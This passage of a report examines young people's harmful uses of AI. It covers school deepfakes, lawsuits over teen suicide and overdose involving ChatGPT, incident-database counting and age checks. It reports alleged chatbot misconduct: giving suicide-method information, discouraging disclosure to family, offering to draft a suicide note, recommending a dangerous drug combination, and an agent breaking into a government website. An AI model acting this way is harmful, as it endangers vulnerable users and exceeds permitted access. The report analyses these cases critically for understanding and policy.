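Supporters of prosecution can point to the scale of some cases and to schools that did too little. They can also cite CDT's 2025 survey, in which 80% of pupils said criminal penalties would be effective at preventing others from sharing sexual deepfakes, while 65% said the same about school-wide discussions of the harm to victims. Among parents, 76% said each measure would be effective.

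These are opinions about deterrence, and the pupils most likely to make an image may not share them. A penalty also cannot deter pupils who have never heard of it, and only 15% of pupils said their school had made clear how it would punish sharing such images. Only 12% said their school had told them about possible criminal or civil penalties.

Supporters of education argue that many young makers don't understand what they are doing. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites surveys in which these makers gave motives such as curiosity, arousal, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. Explaining the harm might stop a curious pupil but is less likely to stop one who wants to humiliate someone. Kristin Woelfel of CDT told Education Week that school policies should also prepare staff to support the pupils in the pictures. Experts quoted there say that punishment has received more attention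 than prevention or victims' concerns.

Schools often severely punish pupils who share sexual deepfakes. In 2023–24, 71% of teachers who knew of pupils being caught said the school had expelled the pupils, suspended them for at least three days or referred them to the police, according to K-12 Dive. The figure in CDT's next survey was 59%, but it came from only 37 teachers, so the fall may be due to chance.

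Prosecution seems easiest to justify when a pupil targets many people, keeps going after a warning or uses the images for blackmail. A criminal record could do lasting damage to a 13-year-old who made one picture and showed it to a friend, without helping the victim much. Either way, schools need to investigate quickly, protect the victim and get the images removed, which they can do before anyone decides whether to prosecute.

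### Is this the most widespread harm by young users?

Sexual deepfakes are very probably the most widespread documented way that young people use AI to harm others. In six months, Japanese police handled 83 sexual deepfake cases involving pupils from the victim's school. In all of 2025, they identified 81 people under 20 for unauthorised computer access. Most of those offences required no AI, whereas sexual deepfakes almost always involve software that did the skilled work. The comparison between the two counts is imperfect because a case that police handle need not lead to an arrest. There are only a handful of known violent plots in which a teenager used a chatbot.

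The actual rate is much less certain. Thorn's survey suggests that between 1% and 3% of American teenagers have made a sexual deepfake, but that range accounts only for sampling error, and the true figure could fall outside it if respondents answered dishonestly or the panel was unrepresentative. The share of victims is probably a few percent in the United States and in some of the countries UNICEF studied, but no survey shows how many were targeted by another pupil. Thorn's and CDT's surveys covering 2026, once published, should make it clearer whether the problem grew that year as fast as the number of Japanese and British reports.

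## Young users who seek information to harm themselves

In the cases described so far, users harmed other people or tried to, but a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide, self-injury or drugs is the one in danger. These cases count as misuse in a broad sense because the user is looking for knowledge that could lead to serious harm. In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 to reach a crisis line.

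### Why the word "misuse" is disputed

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI answered in court that if anything could be called the cause of Adam's death, it was at least partly his own "misuse" of ChatGPT (Booth, 2025, in *USA*). It also pointed out that its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

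Researchers can use "misuse" as a neutral term for any harmful use, but in a lawsuit the term shifts blame from the company to the user, which is hard to justify when the user is a child in distress. Many of these conversations begin with no harmful purpose. Ryan McBain, a RAND researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it is unclear whether chatbots are providing treatment, advice or companionship, and that harmless conversations can go in various directions.

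A chatbot can refuse to help someone plan an attack, but a suicidal teenager who gets only a refusal may be left alone with the problem. The Raine family says OpenAI made ChatGPT more dangerous in May 2024, when it replaced outright refusals with an instruction to keep talking. OpenAI says ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to work through their feelings. Continuing the conversation may help some users and make others more reliant on the chatbot, and there is little evidence on which happens more often.

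### What the Raine family alleges

Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the lawsuit, says the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about ways to end his life, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to draft a suicide note.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages in his account for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

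According to the complaint, his total use also rose steeply, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. Both grew by a similar factor, so the share of his messages about self-harm may hardly have changed. He was still spending far more time on the subject, and by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day. But the figures don't show whether the chatbot made his distress worse or worsening distress led him to use it more.

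Edelson PC also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Raine. These counts don't distinguish encouragement from attempts to help, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

### What OpenAI disputes and what it admits

OpenAI says the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to the company's court filing, the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. The company also says he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

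OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, but said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Much of what each side says could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and then give harmful help, as ChatGPT did with the simulated teenagers in *Fake Friend*. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it less likely that ChatGPT was the only cause, but it could still have contributed. A harmful reply is probably most dangerous to someone who is already at risk.

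On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked. The statement is about ChatGPT in general, so it does not establish what went wrong in Raine's conversations.

The amended complaint adds results from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Raine used. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when each test had several exchanges. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an audit that uses only single questions could miss problems in the longer conversations that matter most here.

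### The lawsuit over drug advice

In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a teenage college student who was probably a legal adult, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the family's claim that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous combination of drugs on the day of the overdose. The family also says ChatGPT failed to warn him that the combination could be fatal. According to the Daily Journal, the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product and practising medicine without a licence.

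Nothing in these accounts suggests that Nelson wanted to hurt himself. His family complains that the answers he received were wrong, whereas in the suicide cases even a correct answer can be dangerous. Refusing every question about drugs would have prevented the bad advice, but it would also withhold warnings from users who intend to take drugs anyway.

ChatGPT's causal role is disputable here too. The lawsuit attributes the death to three substances taken together. ChatGPT recommended two of them, according to press accounts. A court would need to consider what the third contributed and whether Nelson would have taken the same combination without the advice.

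### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says the company advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the free version had no way to check a user's age. It also cites the deaths of Raine and Nelson, but it relies on the families' lawsuits and press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened. It says ChatGPT wrote Raine's suicide note, whereas his family's amended complaint says only that ChatGPT offered to write a first draft.

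Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misled consumers about its safety. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", which include the parental controls it introduced after the Raine lawsuit.

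The states' cases are mainly consumer protection cases about what OpenAI told the public. A court could find that the company made misleading statements about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a win for the states would not settle the families' claims.

### Where the cases stand

No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought 13 cases together, including Raine's, so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path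 forward*, 2026).

After months of dispute over which court should hear Florida's case, a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). No ruling on that request or in the eight newer state cases appears to be public.

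In an earlier case against Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (Daily Journal). The company's free-speech defence therefore could not end the case at that stage. The judge did not rule on what caused the boy's death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

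Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern adults. Of seven filed together in November 2025, six were on behalf of adults and one on behalf of a 17-year-old, according to Fortune (2025). The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how many minors have come to harm.

Some claims do not involve practical information. The father of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If that is right, the chatbot affected what the boy wanted rather than what he could do, so uplift would be the wrong measure of the harm.

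### How many users talk about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first figure amounts to over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). That figure covers all ages, and OpenAI did not say how many were minors. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person can be counted in several weeks.

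OpenAI warns that the estimate is an early one and that its detection system produces some false positives. Because the behaviour is so rare, even a low rate of false positives can distort the estimate. For example, if 0.1% of users had such a conversation, the system might catch 90% of them but also wrongly flag 0.06% of everyone else. The estimate would then be 0.15%, and about 40% of the people flagged would be false positives. Missing many real cases would instead push the estimate down.

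Even an accurate count would not show whether ChatGPT caused suicidal thoughts, because it would not distinguish people who came for help with long-standing thoughts from people whose thoughts began during the conversations. Roughly one in 20 American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many conversations about suicide even if it had no effect on anyone.

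OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentage. If the share had stayed the same, the number of people would have risen to about 1.35 million a week. No later estimate appears to be public.

In its October report, OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It did not publish the pre-update rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many such responses remained. Clinicians who graded answers on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that it is often unclear whether a response is good or bad.

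### Research on teenagers

Most recent research measures how teenagers use chatbots or how chatbots reply, rather than whether users harm themselves. The Florida Attorney General cites several of these studies. In a Common Sense Media survey, 33% of teenage users had discussed something important or serious with an AI instead of a person. In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages, and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The 15% figure does not separate risky behaviour from self-harm, and both of the university's figures depend on how teenagers interpreted what they read.

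Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as troubled adolescents and put harmful proposals to ten chatbots. Three supported a proposal that was a thinly disguised reference to suicide, and nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. Like the other audits, his test does not measure how often real teenagers receive such replies.

Researchers at Drexel University found signs of addiction in teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots. Teenagers who write about a problem online are not typical users, so the study can describe overuse but not estimate how common it is. In a four-week MIT experiment with adults, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned how participants used the chatbot, but not for how long, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

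None of these studies establishes whether teenagers who use chatbots harm themselves more often than similar teenagers who don't.

### What would show that a chatbot contributed

When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, it is easy to report that the chatbot caused the death. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), a machine-written database entry about a 16-year-old in England, says the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death". Its evidence is that he asked for harmful information and obtained it. The chatbot may therefore have contributed, but this evidence does not show that he would have lived without the answer.

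As in the cybercrime cases, complete chat logs are the best place to start. They can show whether the chatbot told the user something new, whether the user acted on it, and how often the chatbot tried to help. But they leave out conversations with friends, searches on other websites, and anything else the user didn't type into the chat.

Investigators also need to establish the order of events. If medical records or messages to friends show that suicidal thoughts began or became more specific only after heavy chatbot use, there is a stronger case that the chatbot contributed. If the thoughts came first, as OpenAI says they did in Raine's case, investigators need to determine whether the chatbot made them worse or made him more likely to act. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a family does not have to prove that it was the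 only cause.

A court can reach a verdict on one death without estimating how chatbots affect teenagers in general. Because most teenagers use chatbots, researchers would need to estimate that effect by comparing heavy users with teenagers who were not heavy users but had similar earlier mental health, family circumstances and social media use.

Such a study would have to be very large if it counted only deaths. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year and heavy chatbot use raised the number to 12. Researchers would have to follow more than four million teenagers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospital visits for self-harm are much more common, so a study that counted those could be far smaller.

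Researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot they expected to be harmful, but a company could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare how they fared over the following weeks with users who didn't yet have it. If users with the safeguard had fewer crises, that would be good evidence that the earlier version had been contributing to them.

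## Incident databases, company reports and the problem of rates

Most of the harms described so far became public as individual cases. Several organisations collect such cases in databases, and journalists often quote the totals as a measure of how much harm AI does. The totals also depend on who is looking for cases and what they count.

### Two incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts reports from anyone. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Reports about the same event should go into one record.

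The database counts a near harm as an incident only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping someone from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. It usually excludes harms that the system's own safeguards prevented. It therefore leaves out most dangerous requests that chatbots refused, so it can't show how often safeguards work.

The editors and researchers running uplift trials both ask what would have happened without AI, but the editors have to answer from news stories and court papers. They seem to apply this test generously. One record concerns a person who reportedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies and concealment before and after the killing of doctoral students in Florida. Nothing in the record's title suggests that the killings depended on the answers.

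In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's front page was 1828. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower, because editors sometimes merge duplicate records.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger database that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in 2025 a news service scanned more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped those about the same event. Language models then classified each AI-related event as an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (possible future harm). Another model wrote the summary and filled in the details from up to three leading articles.

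By 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Many of the monitor's records don't describe misuse. Of 17 records from 9 and 10 November, only four clearly describe people using AI to defraud others or cheat in exams. The others include a forecast of job losses in Germany and a report of limits on new data centres in Norway.

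### How the totals are shaped

The number of records rises when editors search harder. The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched its local news for older cases. The database had added 109 records in the previous three months, some of them from similar searches of Balkan news sources (Atherton's earlier roundup). The increase of about a third therefore doesn't show that harm rose by a third.

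The date of a record can also mislead. Eleven of the 148 records concern chatbots and the risk of self-harm, violence or harm in relationships, but at least nine of those events happened before May. Counting records by the month editors added them would show a rise in chatbot violence in 2026, even though most of it took place in 2025.

Despite these problems, the press presents the totals as trends. In TIME, Booth (2026) used the database's figures to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI use was also growing very fast, so incidents per user may have fallen. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that the database probably misses many incidents because it relies on the media, and that editors keep adding cases to past years.

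The OECD's software has different weaknesses. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A single crime could therefore produce new records at the arrest, the start of the trial and the sentencing, unless the software detects the similarity. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and a record dated 10 November classifies the government's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because of that break-in.

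The models can also misread an article. One record summarises a warning from the police chief of Hyderabad, India, that hackers using AI agents were causing significant financial fraud. Yet the event is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that no actual harm has occurred. Another record, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), is based on studies, not a single event, but according to its explanation, chatbots' help led to deadly attacks. Under the rules of the AI Incident Database, a study of a general pattern isn't an incident.

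The OECD partly corrects for the growth in news about AI by reporting incidents as a share of all AI events in the news. That share has fallen, even though incidents seem to get more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise tracks shares of coverage across 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. But these shares still depend on what the media cover. The share of incidents would fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' profits, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

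### Neither database records who the user was

Neither database has a field for the age or skill of the person who misused the AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a more detailed set of labels for the AI Incident Database. One label records whether a minor was involved, but it covers only minors whom the incident targeted or affected (AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*). Sexual deepfakes of a girl would therefore get the same label whether a 14-year-old or a 45-year-old made them.

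Researchers can sometimes find the user's age in the text. For example, titles in the AI Incident Database mention school students in Texas and Tasmania who reportedly made fake nude images of classmates. But a search for words like "student" or "teen" also finds victims, and misses any young offender whose age the press did not report. The user's skill is even harder to find, because news stories mention it less often than age.

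### What AI companies publish

AI companies have better evidence than either database because they have records of users' conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish threat reports on selected cases of misuse. Their 2025 reports describe AI's effect on unskilled users differently. Anthropic's August report, which included the British ransomware seller, presented AI as lowering the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. In November, Google warned that a maturing black market in AI tools was making attacks easier for less skilled people. In April, Microsoft had said something similar about fraud.

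These statements may all be accurate, because the companies see different users and report on different ones. OpenAI's reports often cover professional groups, some linked to governments, and these groups have less to gain from basic help than amateurs do. All four reports also predate RAND's 2026 retest, which showed how much an agent can do without a skilled user, so they are a poor guide to what beginners can do now.

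Companies also choose which cases to publish. A case they caught early makes them look vigilant, while one they handled badly may lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, but the public learned of the ban only after the shooting.

Some companies also publish totals, such as the number of accounts they have banned. One person may have several accounts, and a company may ban accounts for spam or for breaking rules that have little to do with dangerous misuse. Without a breakdown by reason, age and severity, readers can learn almost nothing about young or unskilled users from a total in the millions.

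Reports to child-protection bodies are more specific but just as hard to interpret as a trend. OpenAI sent 947 reports to NCMEC, the US hotline, in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Its user numbers grew roughly fourfold over about the same period, which would explain only a small part of the 80-fold rise. OpenAI had also introduced more ways to upload images and expanded its capacity to review reports, so better detection could account for much of the rest. The companies don't publish comparable figures for referrals to the police.

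Incident databases also include information from company disclosures. The AI Incident Database, for example, records Google's allegation that a criminal group used Gemini to build fake websites for text-message scams. If a company report and a database both mention the same kind of misuse, they may be relying on the same evidence.

### The same plots divided by different totals

A rate depends on its denominator, the total by which the number of cases is divided. More than a billion people use AI, so ICCT's twelve violent plots involving a chatbot come to fewer than one for every 80 million users. Almost none of those users would ever plan an attack, with or without a chatbot, so dividing by all of them can make even a serious problem look negligible.

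Dividing the number of plots involving a chatbot by the number of all plots shows how common they are, but both counts have to cover the same places and dates. ICCT's full list covers Europe and North America and runs into 2026, whereas the 45 attacks mentioned earlier come from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), which covers only the EU in 2025.

Of the seven plots described earlier, only the school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, took place in the EU in 2025. Europol counts only what national authorities classify as terrorism, and it lists no attack in Finland. Its total therefore excludes the stabbing, and adding it gives a share of one plot in 46.

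In the United States, three of the seven plots happened in 2025. If ISD's count of 74 for that year includes all three, they make up about 4% of the total. The AI Incident Database also lists an allegation that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Including that attack would raise the share to about 5%.

| Plots with a reported chatbot role | Divided by | Result |
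|---|---|---|
| 12 in Europe and North America, nearly all since January 2025 | More than 1 billion AI users worldwide | Fewer than 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in the EU in 2025 | Europol's 45 attacks plus Pirkkala | About 2% |
| 3 in the United States in 2025 | ISD's 74 attacks and disrupted plots | About 4% |

Even a properly matched share doesn't show whether chatbots make attacks more likely unless it is compared with chatbot use among similar people. Suppose half of the people similar to the American plotters used chatbots. If chatbots made no difference, about 37 of the 74 plots should have involved a user. If using one doubled the chance that a person would plot an attack, about 49 should have. With reliable information on all 74 cases, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At present, they have public reports of chatbot use in three or four cases and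 no systematic record of whether anyone checked for it in the others.

Such a study would also have to compare plotters with people of the same age and sex. Many terrorism suspects in the EU are teenagers, and Europol says 436 of the 486 people arrested in 2025 were male. Young people use chatbots more than older people, so a high rate of use among suspects might only reflect their age.

### Errors in both directions

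Many cases are never counted. Police don't search every suspect's chats, and the suspect may have deleted them. If the user ran an open-weight model on a home computer, no company has a copy. A school may also deal with a deepfake privately. Europol says that terrorists and violent extremists used AI for research when preparing attacks, but doesn't say how often.

Atherton and McGregor think the AI Incident Database over-represents wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and stories in English. An ordinary case of misuse by a teenager in a small town, reported only in a local language, could easily go unnoticed.

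A change in police practice can look like a change in crime. If 40 plotters used a chatbot each year and police searched the chats of one in ten, they would find about four cases. If police searched half of the plotters' chats the next year, they would find about 20, a fivefold rise in known cases with no change in the number of plotters using chatbots.

Other cases are counted when they shouldn't be. A reporter may call an offence an AI crime because police found a chatbot on the suspect's phone, even if the suspect used it only for homework. A security company has a commercial interest in describing an attacker as an amateur who used AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause and severity is unavoidable.

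The errors do not necessarily cancel out. Missed cases are probably most common among everyday harms such as school deepfakes, while doubtful cases are more likely to be counted when an event is already in the news. The databases may therefore make violent plots look more common, relative to bullying with fake images, than they are.

### What a usable record would hold

Five more pieces of information would make an incident record far more useful for studying non-expert misuse. The table compares them with the OECD's record of the attack on the Japanese streaming service Bandai Channel.

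| Information needed | Why it matters | What the OECD record holds |
|---|---|---|
| User's age | Separates minors from adults | 15, but only in the summary |
| Prior skill | Shows whether the user was a novice | Nothing |
| What the AI supplied | Separates a whole program from a small correction | Says ChatGPT helped to create the program |
| What else was available | Gives a baseline | Nothing |
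| Outcome | Separates attempts from harm | About 46,000 cancelled accounts and a suspended service |

Each entry should also give its source, since a suspect's claim about their own skill is weaker evidence than a chat log. An age band instead of an exact age would be enough for most research and would make minors harder to identify.

Police and researchers would need to fill in the same record for crimes in which they looked for AI use and found none, and mark cases in which nobody looked. These entries would supply the missing denominator for calculating rates. They would be easiest to collect for terrorism, because Europol already gathers reports of every attack from EU governments and could ask them whether investigators had examined the suspect's use of AI.

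## Age limits, age checks and parental controls

Incident records rarely include the user's age, and chatbot companies often don't know it either. A company that wants to give minors different answers, or keep them out, first has to work out which users are minors. Methods for doing this are called age assurance.

### Five ways to establish age

Most services start by asking for a date of birth, and a child can easily type a false one. Stronger methods require more effort from the user or collect more information about them.

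| Method | What it demands of the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | Typing a date | Nobody checks it |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | Some people have no document, and someone has to handle the copy |
| Face estimate | A live picture | Errors of a year or more are common |
| Inference from behaviour | Nothing directly | The company has to analyse how the person uses the service |
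| Device signal | An age entered when setting up the phone or computer | It is only as reliable as the age entered |

The device signal is the newest of these methods to enter law. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which starts to apply in January 2027, the operating system or app store sends each app the user's age bracket. The app doesn't receive the exact birth date, and nobody has to upload a document. A parent setting up a child's phone has less reason to lie about the child's age than the child does, but the signal will be wrong if a child uses an adult's device.

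### How accurate the checks are

In 2025, an independent trial for the Australian government assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The government announced that the trial had found age assurance "practical and achievable". But *Part D* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial's report, which covers facial and similar age estimates, says that accuracy varies in poor conditions and that Indigenous people are under-represented. Biometric Update quotes a finding of more false positives among people with darker skin and those aged 16 to 20. According to Identity Week, errors are inevitable for users close to 16, so services need another method to correct them.

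Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, says the evidence contradicted some of the trial's favourable claims. The group's chair resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025, before the final report came out. The trial still shows that the technology works well enough to use, but whether its error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose age it misjudges.

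The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses large sets of photographs to test how well algorithms estimate age from faces. In 2014, NIST found that the best algorithm was wrong by 4.3 years on average and estimated 67% of people's ages to within five years. In 2024, an algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for 13- to 16-year-olds (Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*). The two figures cover different age groups, so comparing them may overstate or understate the progress. NIST had added a newer Yoti algorithm to its tests by January 2026, so the best systems may now do better (Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*).

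An average error of 1.88 years is small enough to tell a child from a 30-year-old, but too large to reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low, about a third of people who have just turned 17 would look 18 or older, compared with a tenth of those who have just turned 15 and fewer than 2% of those who have just turned 13. About a fifth of people who have just turned 20 would look under 18. A company could reduce the share of these 17-year-olds who pass to about 5% by accepting only people who look at least 21, but two thirds of these 20-year-olds would then need to prove their age in another way.

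### What the errors mean for a whole service

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its age check catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, so it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, and 10 minors pass as adults. The check classifies 94.5% of users correctly, but a third of the people it restricts are adults.

The proportion depends heavily on how many users are minors. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the same check would restrict 18 minors and 49 adults, so most of the people asked to prove their age would be adults.

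ChatGPT's figures are similar to those in the first example. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week and that OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million young people. If the system also wrongly classed 5% of roughly 900 million adults as minors, it would restrict 45 million adults.

The failure rate among teenagers who lie about their age could also be much higher than 12%. If the 12% figure covers all minors, and four in five of them gave their real age and were recognised, the system would have missed 60% of the rest. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

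### What OpenAI does

OpenAI began using age prediction widely in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The software bases its predictions on general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or who the system estimates are under 18, automatically get ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

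Adults the system mistakes for minors can keep using the restricted version or verify their age through another company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were put in the teenage version and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy.

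The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT moves teenagers who register as adults to its teenage version. In repeated tests over many days, none of the adult-registered accounts were switched, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it (Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). Adults pretending to be teenagers may be harder to recognise because they may not use ChatGPT at the same hours or in the same way as real teenagers, but that doesn't explain why accounts stayed on the adult version after the user gave an age of 13.

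### Whether parental controls work

Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, manage some settings and receive alerts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations", but they cannot read the conversations. The alerts are meant to let parents step in without constant surveillance, so it matters a great deal whether the alerts arrive.

Parents often received no alert. The institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering one. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. CCDH, using a different test, also found in November that ChatGPT almost never notified parents. Waiting for a pattern before sending an alert may reduce false alarms, but a parent could miss the first serious warning sign.

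The institute also ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the teenage version of ChatGPT appeared in August 2026, more than 4,000 prompts in all. This is the closest to a controlled test of a product for minors, although OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at the same time. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer the user to crisis services in more than one in four cases that warranted it, and some protections got worse. Some companies whose products the institute evaluates help to fund it, but it says they have no control over its findings.

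Even reliable parental controls would cover only the families who set them up. Each company's controls also apply only to its own service, and a teenager who wants to hide something from a parent can use another chatbot or open a second account.

### Rules at other companies

Google and OpenAI allow people to use their main chatbots from the age of 13. Google also offers younger children access through parent-supervised accounts. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18.

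The biggest change was Character.AI's decision in November 2025 to stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters and offer them guided story-making instead. Several families had already sued over harm to their children. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but kept its general assistant open to them. Both decisions concerned teenagers' relationships with artificial characters. They would do little to limit access to technical information, because a general chatbot usually answers technical questions better than a fictional character does.

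*Killer Apps* found that Claude refused most reliably, but Anthropic has a higher age limit, so a 15-year-old who obeys the rules has to choose among chatbots that did worse in the test.

### California's laws

California has gone further than most places in regulating chatbots for minors. Its first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026)).

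In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Almost a year later, he signed a compromise, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. The state Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

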